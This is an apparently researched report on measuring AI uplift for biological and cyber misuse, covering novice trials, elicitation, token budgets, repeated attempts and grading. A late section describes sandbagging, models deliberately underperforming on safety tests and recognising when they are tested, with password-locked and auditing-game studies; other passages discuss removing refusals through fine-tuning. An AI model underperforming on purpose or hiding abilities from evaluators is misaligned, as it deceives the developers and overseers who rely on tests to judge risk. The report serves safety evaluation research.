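Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to long programming tasks. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated, using models for one question and only the internet for the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without models. Participants had 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

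Zhang and colleagues report that participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. It means that models multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The two figures are similar only because accuracy was low. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, a factor of only 1.6.

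On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts without models scored 31%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

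Models didn't help on every problem. On a long virology design task, participants scored 53% with models and 58% without, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main paper on the subject and suspect that this removed the part of the work where models would have helped most. On one of the programming tasks, both groups scored zero.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices would have done better by copying that model's answers. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when they compared answers from different models. Someone who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one. An attacker who trusted the models more could therefore have got more help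 from them than these novices did, at least on this kind of question.

When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models. Trusting the answers without checking them would still have been risky.

The trial has several weaknesses as a measure of novice uplift. Ten people answered all the written questions, so the result depends heavily on whether those ten resemble other novices. Some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. A few found questions from two of the sets online. The longest task had an error in its instructions, so Zhang and colleagues could not grade people and models on exactly the same criteria. These faults make the exact figure of 4.16 doubtful, but they probably don't account for gains as large as 5% to 28%.

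### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the other trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates. It gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI models, then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran without safety classifiers.

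Participants worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Active Site gave participants the goal of each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

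Models made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing three core tasks. The table shows how many people succeeded. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means people with models succeeded more often. The counts for individual tasks are calculated from the published rates and ratios.

| | With models (77 people) | Internet alone (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
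|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The models' clearest benefit was keeping cells alive. More people succeeded at this with models than without, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, which was a significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes the people who dropped out.

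The researchers also recorded partial progress. Each task had a milestone, an easier goal on the way to success, and in three of the last four tasks more people reached it with models. In the task of measuring genetic material, 18% reached it with models and 9% without. The researchers then divided those four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of the steps the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who drops out at the first step of a task also misses all the later ones, so a single early advantage can put one group ahead at every step of that task.

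Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The trial could have overstated or understated how much models would help a real attacker. Success was easier for participants because they didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain materials, and because Active Site supplied what they needed for later tasks, so they never had to carry their own work through from start to finish. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a commentary on the trial, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate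 or underestimate real-world effects.

### What the null result rules out

The laboratory trial's main result is too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help novices do biology, although the trial is sometimes cited as evidence of this. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the data are compatible with a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with models.

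The result does make a very large gain in percentage points unlikely, because the interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, a difference of 21.6 points. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents forecast rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a difference of 15 points. Both expected differences are well outside the interval.

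In relative terms, however, the planners and the forecasters both expected models to slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial can't exclude a doubling. The result could reassure a developer who had decided in advance to tolerate an uplift of up to 10 percentage points, but not one who considered any doubling unacceptable. The second standard may be more appropriate for rare, catastrophic harm, since twice as many successful attacks could mean twice as many deaths even if nearly all attempts still fail.

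The estimates are imprecise mainly because the tasks were much harder than expected. In pilot simulations, the researchers had estimated success rates without models of 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus. The actual rates were 18% and 12%. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. With so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. A larger pilot might have revealed this floor effect in time.

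### The later estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the effect of AI help varies from task to task around a common average, so the results for one task inform the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in ability between participants. The researchers estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

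This estimate uses more of the data than the main result does, but it deserves less weight because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. They already knew that the group with AI models was ahead on four of the five tasks, so a positive combined estimate was predictable. Other reasonable analyses might have given a different estimate. The researchers partly addressed this concern by fitting four versions of the statistical model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates, and by choosing among them based on how well they predicted the data.

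The 1.42 figure is also for a single typical task, while an attacker has to complete a whole chain of tasks. For the core sequence, the same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The main result and the pooled estimate are compatible, because both intervals include no effect, a modest benefit and a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect, and interprets the other results as signs of modest help. That seems fair for similar novices using mid-2025 models, if "large" means roughly the effect the trial's planners expected.

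### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people attribute the laboratory result to novices' lack of tacit knowledge. On this view, a model can tell a novice what to do, but the novice still can't do it. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues studied the DNA task using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and decide how to join them. A model should be particularly useful for this desk work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed. This suggested that most failures happened in the hands-on work.

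But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong way to join them. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked. The table divides the 77 participants who had models by how far they got.

| Outcome of the DNA task | Participants with models |
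|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used an approach that could not work | 31 |
| Used a workable approach but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41%, compared with 21% in the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This is probably an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose unworkable approaches would have failed anyway for another reason.

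The reanalysis gives a clearer explanation for why many people with models failed than for the lack of uplift. In the original trial, 14 people succeeded at the DNA task without models. To show how much the wrong advice reduced uplift, researchers would also need to know how often the group without models chose a wrong approach. Still, the finding weakens the claim that novices had good instructions but couldn't carry them out.

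Other evidence suggests that hands-on skill is a real barrier. Chan and colleagues conclude from the controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial obstacles. Even in the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach did not succeed. More than four-fifths of the group with models failed to produce the harmless virus, although they had eight weeks, good equipment and unlimited attempts.

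Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as an obstacle to misuse, because the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a novice without supervision can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, but needs months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest kinds of misuse may need only basic skills, which many people already have, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

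The trial gives this argument some support. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the participants without models succeeded. The number of biology degrees is weaker evidence. It shows that many people can learn these skills with teachers, tested instructions and several years of study, but not that an isolated novice would learn them quickly. It is more relevant to threat profiles in which the attacker already has some training.

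Both explanations are probably right for different people and different steps. In the DNA task, wrong approaches stopped 31 people and later problems stopped 17. The models' clearest benefit was in keeping cells alive, which is largely hands-on, and they showed no benefit in the task that began with a problem on paper. This doesn't fit the idea that models help with thinking but not with physical work. Active Site likewise saw signs that models helped with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. Participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive, whereas in the DNA task the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

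### Why the two trials differ

Both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others, so the age of the models can't explain much of the gap between their results. Newer models may explain why the computer-based trial found much more uplift than the 2024 trials, though those trials also used different tasks and participants.

The way each trial counted success explains more. Zhang and colleagues counted each answer separately, while the main result in the laboratory counted only people who completed three hard tasks. Suppose that participants in the computer-based trial had passed only if they answered three questions correctly in a row. If each answer was independent, the chances of passing would have been:

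With models: 0.17³ ≈ 0.5%

Without models: 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

With 77 people in each group, fewer than one person per group would be expected to pass. The trial would almost certainly have found no significant difference, even though models more than tripled accuracy on each question. In reality, people who answered one question correctly would tend to answer the others correctly too, so a few more would pass, but the trial would still lose most of its ability to detect uplift.

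The difference in counting also affected statistical power. Zhang and colleagues planned for roughly 400 answers to the written questions, and the same people worked both with and without models, which removes some of the effect of differences between individuals. The main laboratory comparison depends on only nine people who completed the core tasks. The number of people still matters when there are many answers, because 400 answers from ten people would give a fairly precise estimate for those ten but a much weaker one for novices in general.

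The tasks also differed in how much of the problem users had to define themselves. In the computer-based trial, novices could paste a written problem into a model, but in the laboratory they first had to work out what to ask. One kind of problem was fairly similar in both trials. On a computer-based programming task about designing DNA fragments, participants scored 78% with models and 17% without. In the laboratory, 27 of the 60 people with models who requested materials used the wrong pieces of DNA. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different and the participants in the first could program, but it fits the explanation that models helped most when somebody else had already defined the problem.

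Skill in using models probably mattered too, though it is hard to separate from the other differences. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so they couldn't have shown a model a photograph of their cells. Some barely used the models. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive. If skill made a difference, it was probably in what people asked and whether they noticed mistakes, rather than in how often they asked.

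The longer time allowed in the laboratory trial may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. People with eight weeks can watch videos, fail and try again, while someone with 90 minutes to answer a question may not even find the right web page. With more time, the models would have less effect on who eventually succeeds but would still affect how quickly they do, which fits the results for keeping cells alive. If so, the models would help an attacker in a hurry more than one with plenty of time.

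Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. Averaging 4.16 and 0.79, for instance, would be a mistake, as would treating one as a correction of the other. The first estimates how much models improve the odds of answering a difficult biology question, and the second compares how often novices complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues want future evaluations to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. This would show more clearly at which stage between a good answer and a finished experiment a model's effect disappears.

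### What newer models might change

If the laboratory result was mainly due to participants' lack of physical skill, better models should help only a little more, but if it was largely due to wrong advice, uplift could rise quickly as models make fewer mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better, so they think a new trial might find more uplift.

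Better advice could prevent failures among people who chose a wrong approach. It would do less for the 17 who had a workable approach and still failed, unless the models could also work out what was going wrong in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark that tests part of this ability, using 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. No novices took part, so the benchmark can't show whether a person would give the model the right data or act correctly on its answer.

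Newer human trials, such as those of Amazon's unreleased model and of Beam, have mostly relied on graded written plans. This avoids the cost of laboratory work but can't settle the dispute over hands-on skill. The most direct test would repeat Active Site's trial with current models and the same tasks, keeping the internet-only group and adding one with mid-2025 models. Researchers could then measure both the total uplift and how much of it came from better models. They would also need more participants or easier tasks, because a repeat with nine successes would be almost as inconclusive as the original.

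Such trials are slow compared with model development. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models. GovAI's commentary recommends regular trials, ideally one every six months, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. It says the main obstacle is finding skilled people to run them, not the cost. It also recommends pilot studies of how much models help experts, since neither 2026 trial tested whether a model would help a trained biologist in the laboratory.

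## Elicitation: how hard evaluators try to bring out what the model can do

In the computer-based trial, novices often got worse results with a model than it could get alone. Evaluators who test a model without human participants can have the same problem. If they word a task badly, leave out a useful tool or stop the run too early, the score partly reflects their own limits as users. Elicitation means removing those obstacles.

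### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a practice system without cheating or recalling a published solution, it can do so, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and computing it was given. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI says it tries to approximate what the attacker in its threat profile could get from the model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available, and adds fine-tuning (further training) if it plans to publish the weights. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

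AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, agrees that evaluations give a lower bound but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer that wants to release a model needs evidence of what the model can't do. But David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

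To turn a lower bound into a rough ceiling, evaluators need to assume something about how much the score could rise with further elicitation. Thorough elicitation makes that assumption easier to defend. Suppose a model solves 3% of a set of puzzles after skilled people have spent weeks trying to raise its score, and no method they tried added more than two points. A new prompt is unlikely to raise the score to 60% the following month. Evaluators who tried one prompt once couldn't make this argument, even if they also measured 3%.

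### Refusals, tools and scaffolds

A refusal can make a capable model look harmless. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss on long written questions about biological threats. The version for release scored 0 because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it knew more biology. Removing refusals couldn't have raised its scores on the hacking tests, because it had never refused those. Readers need the refusal rate next to every capability score, because a model that scored zero by refusing could still help someone who gets past its safeguards, unlike one that scored zero by answering wrongly.

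The value of a tool also depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. In the hacking puzzles, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Evaluators can also add hints to the prompt. On OpenAI's five practice networks, every model failed every attempt without hints. But hints can make the task easier instead of bringing out more of the model's ability. A hint that only an experienced intruder could write is appropriate when testing what a state team could do with the model, because state teams employ such people, but it would make a test of what novices could do misleading.

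A better scaffold may add little if the model can't make use of it. Wallace and colleagues tried three additions to their main method for testing gpt-oss, including having the model propose several next steps at each stage and choose the best. None raised its hacking scores by more than four percentage points, and none would have brought it level with o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time poorly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Those results are from August 2025, and models released a few months later could do much more with the same kind of help.

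### Longer runs

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on a task, often by capping the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) it can read and write. Until late 2025, a higher limit rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, found that this had changed with models released from November 2025. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. The scaffold allowed such long runs by replacing earlier work with a summary whenever the record grew too long for the model to read at once. UK AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than from better models.

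Low token limits mainly hide success on long tasks. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, a hacking or programming task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished the 20-hour practice network "The Last Ones" until it had at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded that every model failed, mainly because of the limit.

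The token limit therefore has a large effect on the time horizons that UK AISI uses to track progress. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon on hacking puzzles from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it is an extrapolation: the longest puzzle in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is within the range of the puzzles.

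Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A developer that keeps the same low limit for every release to make scores comparable will therefore tend to underestimate its newest model most, which is the model it has to decide about.

Longer runs don't help equally in every field. In a UK AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measures misuse, but the results show how much the effect varies. The table gives the average gain when the token limit rose from the top of the usual range to the study's new limit.

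| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
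| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the limits were already high. The medical result is more surprising, because the score hardly changed even though the limit rose more than 600-fold. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, longer runs would raise hacking scores more than scores on written biology questions. But the models gained 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where they also had no tools. Evaluators should measure the effect on their own biology tests rather than assume it is small.

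### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also start again after a failure. The earlier figure of 87% for a model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts is one minus the chance that 100 attempts in a row all fail:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A developer who reports "2%" and one who reports "87%" could be describing the same model.

The calculation can overstate the effect of repetition when success rates vary widely between tasks. Suppose a model always solves the same one of 50 puzzles and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 2%, but after 100 attempts at each puzzle it has still solved only that one. To distinguish this model from one with a 2% chance of solving each puzzle, evaluators have to run each task many times and report the results for each task separately.

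The 87% is also useful only to someone who can recognise a success. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether he got into the system. In biology, the model might give 100 different answers to a laboratory problem, two of them right, and a novice would have no way to tell which. If each answer took a week to test, five weeks of work would give him only about a 10% chance of finding a right one.

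Even a crude way of checking answers would help a user a lot. Suppose a model gives him 100 answers, two of them right, and his check accepts every right answer and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. About 12 answers would pass, including the two right ones, so each answer he tried would have about a one in six chance of being right. This is one reason a trained biologist may get much more from repeated attempts than a novice does. A developer who measures only the share of correct answers will miss this difference between users.

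McFadyen and colleagues let models answer the same question repeatedly and measured how much it helped to tell them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, later answers added 25 points to the first answer's score with this feedback and 9 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points with feedback, 13 without) and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks.

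Even the 9 points are generous, because a question counted as solved if any of the answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on the medical one. There, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, which a person relying on the model might well have followed.

Whether many short runs bring out more than one long run depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts instead of using them all in one, the share of medical conversations with at least one good reply rose from 50% to 78%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of solved tasks rose only from 67% to 70%. Software tasks need enough tokens in a single run to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. The medical gain is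 large, but only someone who can identify the best of ten replies would benefit from it.

Some attackers can't risk repeated failures even if they can recognise success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public source code on its own computers, where nobody sees the failures. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the owner.

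### OpenAI's worst-case test

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can train the model further, so a test of the released version may miss much of the danger. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, done before the model's release, tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. The assumed attacker had a computing budget of at least $1 million but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with o3 and with three downloadable models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which it requires strong safeguards.

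In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the downloadable models, though often by a small margin, and it was much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made no clear difference, and every version scored at or below o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what was already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

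The comparison with other downloadable models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the others, as an attacker could have. This error makes a decision about release more cautious. The comparison with o3 is less cautious, because it depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was safe enough, and because OpenAI may not have found the best way to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds basic, so the "worst case" in the title means the worst that one well-equipped team achieved in 2025.

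### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can't try everything, so they can use the threat profile to decide when to stop. If the attacker has $10,000 and a week, the test should use about the same resources. NIST tells evaluators who can't match the attacker's resources to allow for the gap when they interpret the result.

Too much elicitation can overstate the risk. A score that depends on an expert-built scaffold, a million dollars of training and an evaluator who confirms each correct answer is weak evidence of what a lone novice could do. A developer might then restrict a useful model because of an attacker who doesn't exist. McFadyen and colleagues think evaluators need results at both high budgets, to show what well-funded groups could achieve, and low budgets, to show what almost anyone could. Reporting two scores, each labelled with the attacker it represents, would answer this objection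 better than reporting a single compromise score.

For hacking tests, though, evaluators are more likely to spend too little than too much. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The small criminal group described earlier, with at least $50,000, could pay for 5,000 average runs against a single target. McFadyen and colleagues ran each puzzle five times per model. An attacker needs only one target, but evaluators have to pay for every puzzle, and running all 71 in that study 100 times would cost about $71,000 per model.

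The objection is also weaker for costly fine-tuning, because others may use the model that one group paid to fine-tune. People have already published versions of other downloadable models with the refusals removed. If a skilled group published a model it had trained for harm, a novice could download and use it. When a model's weights are published, the relevant budget is therefore that of the richest group likely to share its work.

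Evaluators can also stop when more effort no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if its slope at the limit is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate the slope from the last doubling:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A model's curve counts as level if the last doubling of the token budget raised its success rate by less than about 0.3 percentage points. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens. But the rule is very strict for a test of this size. Each model tried 71 puzzles five times, for a total of 355 attempts, so two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens were enough to count as improvement. The finding shows that 50 million tokens didn't reveal everything these models could do, but a model could count as still improving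 with very little left to gain.

A model's performance curve can level off before the model reaches its ceiling, for instance because the test is too easy. When UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its practice networks, its performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. The later version's curve levelled off on "The Last Ones", where it was already completing most of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve levelled off too, but apparently because the model wasn't good enough to get further. Time limits and a poor scaffold can also flatten a curve. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

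Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed when each costs $2, 25% when each costs $10, and 40% when each costs $40. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and $100. UK AISI presents the lowest point, here $10 per attempt, as a way to measure capability without overspending. It is a sensible guide to what a profit-seeking criminal would do. But a state that wants to enter one particular network would care more about the 40% success rate than the price, and an evaluator who stopped at $10 per attempt would have missed that rate.

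No stopping rule covers methods that people invent after the release. The effect can be large. In February 2026, UK AISI published a trend in time horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens, and by July it was reporting horizons several times as long at 50 million tokens for the same kind of puzzle. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations as needed, which helps only if the company can still add safeguards or restrict access. Falling prices have a similar effect, because a run that only a state can afford today may be cheap in two years. NIST suggests allowing a margin of safety for such changes.

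### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model might instead do worse in a safety test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research category. The company would respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by using a cautious upper estimate based on results where the model wasn't sandbagging. Both responses require evaluators to suspect sandbagging first.

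Researchers have studied elicitation by building models with known hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability without the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team create models that underperformed and another team try to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones, and methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model imitated a weaker one well. Training on correct examples recovered the hidden performance but sometimes also improved the ordinary models, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

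These results support fine-tuning as a precaution even when nobody can detect underperformance. But outside testers often can't fine-tune a closed model, and for some dangerous tasks nobody has correct examples that are safe to use. The researchers also created the underperformance themselves, and fine-tuning on a few examples might not undo underperformance that a model learned during ordinary training.

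Evaluators can look for suspicious gaps between related scores, which may mean a model is holding back. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, for a different reason: to learn whether removing some biology from gpt-oss's training data had weakened it. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests, so gpt-oss showed no unexplained weakness. A model that matched o4-mini on general science but did far worse on dangerous biology would deserve a closer look. This check would miss a model that held back by a similar amount on every test.

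A model can underperform selectively only if it can tell tests from real use. This is sometimes possible even in a closed environment, as UK AISI found when an agent worked out the institute's name. Any competent model could recognise a capture-the-flag puzzle as a test, but this would matter only if it made the model try less hard.

Evaluators can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it is holding back, but that reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer. Evaluators currently have no dependable way to detect a model that holds back consistently, leaves no trace of this in its reasoning and can't be trained on correct examples of the task.

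## Grading answers and counting successes

After a run ends, evaluators decide whether the model succeeded, and errors at this stage can be as large as those from poor elicitation. Suppose an AI system grades 1,000 of a model's answers, of which 20 are correct. If it passes 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it counts 18 real successes and 49 false ones. The reported success rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

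Two guidance documents from 2026 deal with such problems. In January, NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. That guidance, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It doesn't cover uplift studies, red-teaming or the interpretation of results.

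### Three ways of grading

The simplest of the three grading procedures in Appendix C is to compare the model's answer with a known correct one. NIST notes that this works only for certain questions, such as multiple-choice or numerical ones. The procedure is easy to repeat, but a model can earn marks without knowing the answer. If each question has four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%. If it can also rule out two obviously wrong options every time, it will score about 60%.

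NIST recommends giving multiple-choice questions plausible wrong options (distractors) and running a small comparison with open-ended versions of the same questions. If the score falls from 60% to 20% without the options, two-thirds of the original score came from the multiple-choice format.

Automatic grading can also influence what evaluators test. The International Network warns that such grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score. In biology, evaluators could end up testing whether a model recalls facts instead of whether it can give advice on a failed experiment, even though a novice may need that advice more.

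For open-ended answers, an expert can judge each one against a rubric, a list of criteria that may give partial credit. Experts disagree, and a simple percentage can hide how much. Suppose two experts each pass 10 of the same 100 answers and agree on 90 of the 100. They both passed only five answers, and each passed five that the other failed. If they had each passed one answer in ten at random, they would still have agreed 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is:

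(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

When evaluators compare a model with human experts, they should use blinding, as in human trials, so that graders don't know which answers came from people. Blinded graders who agree can still share a mistake, such as passing instructions that would fail in a laboratory. NIST suggests checking rubric scores against uplift studies to see whether the answers that experts rate highly lead to success.

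An AI judge can apply a rubric to thousands of answers, but NIST warns that automated grading can introduce further error. The judge in the opening example would report a 73% success rate for a model whose true rate was 80%. It scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, which shrinks the measured gap between a new model and a weaker reference model.

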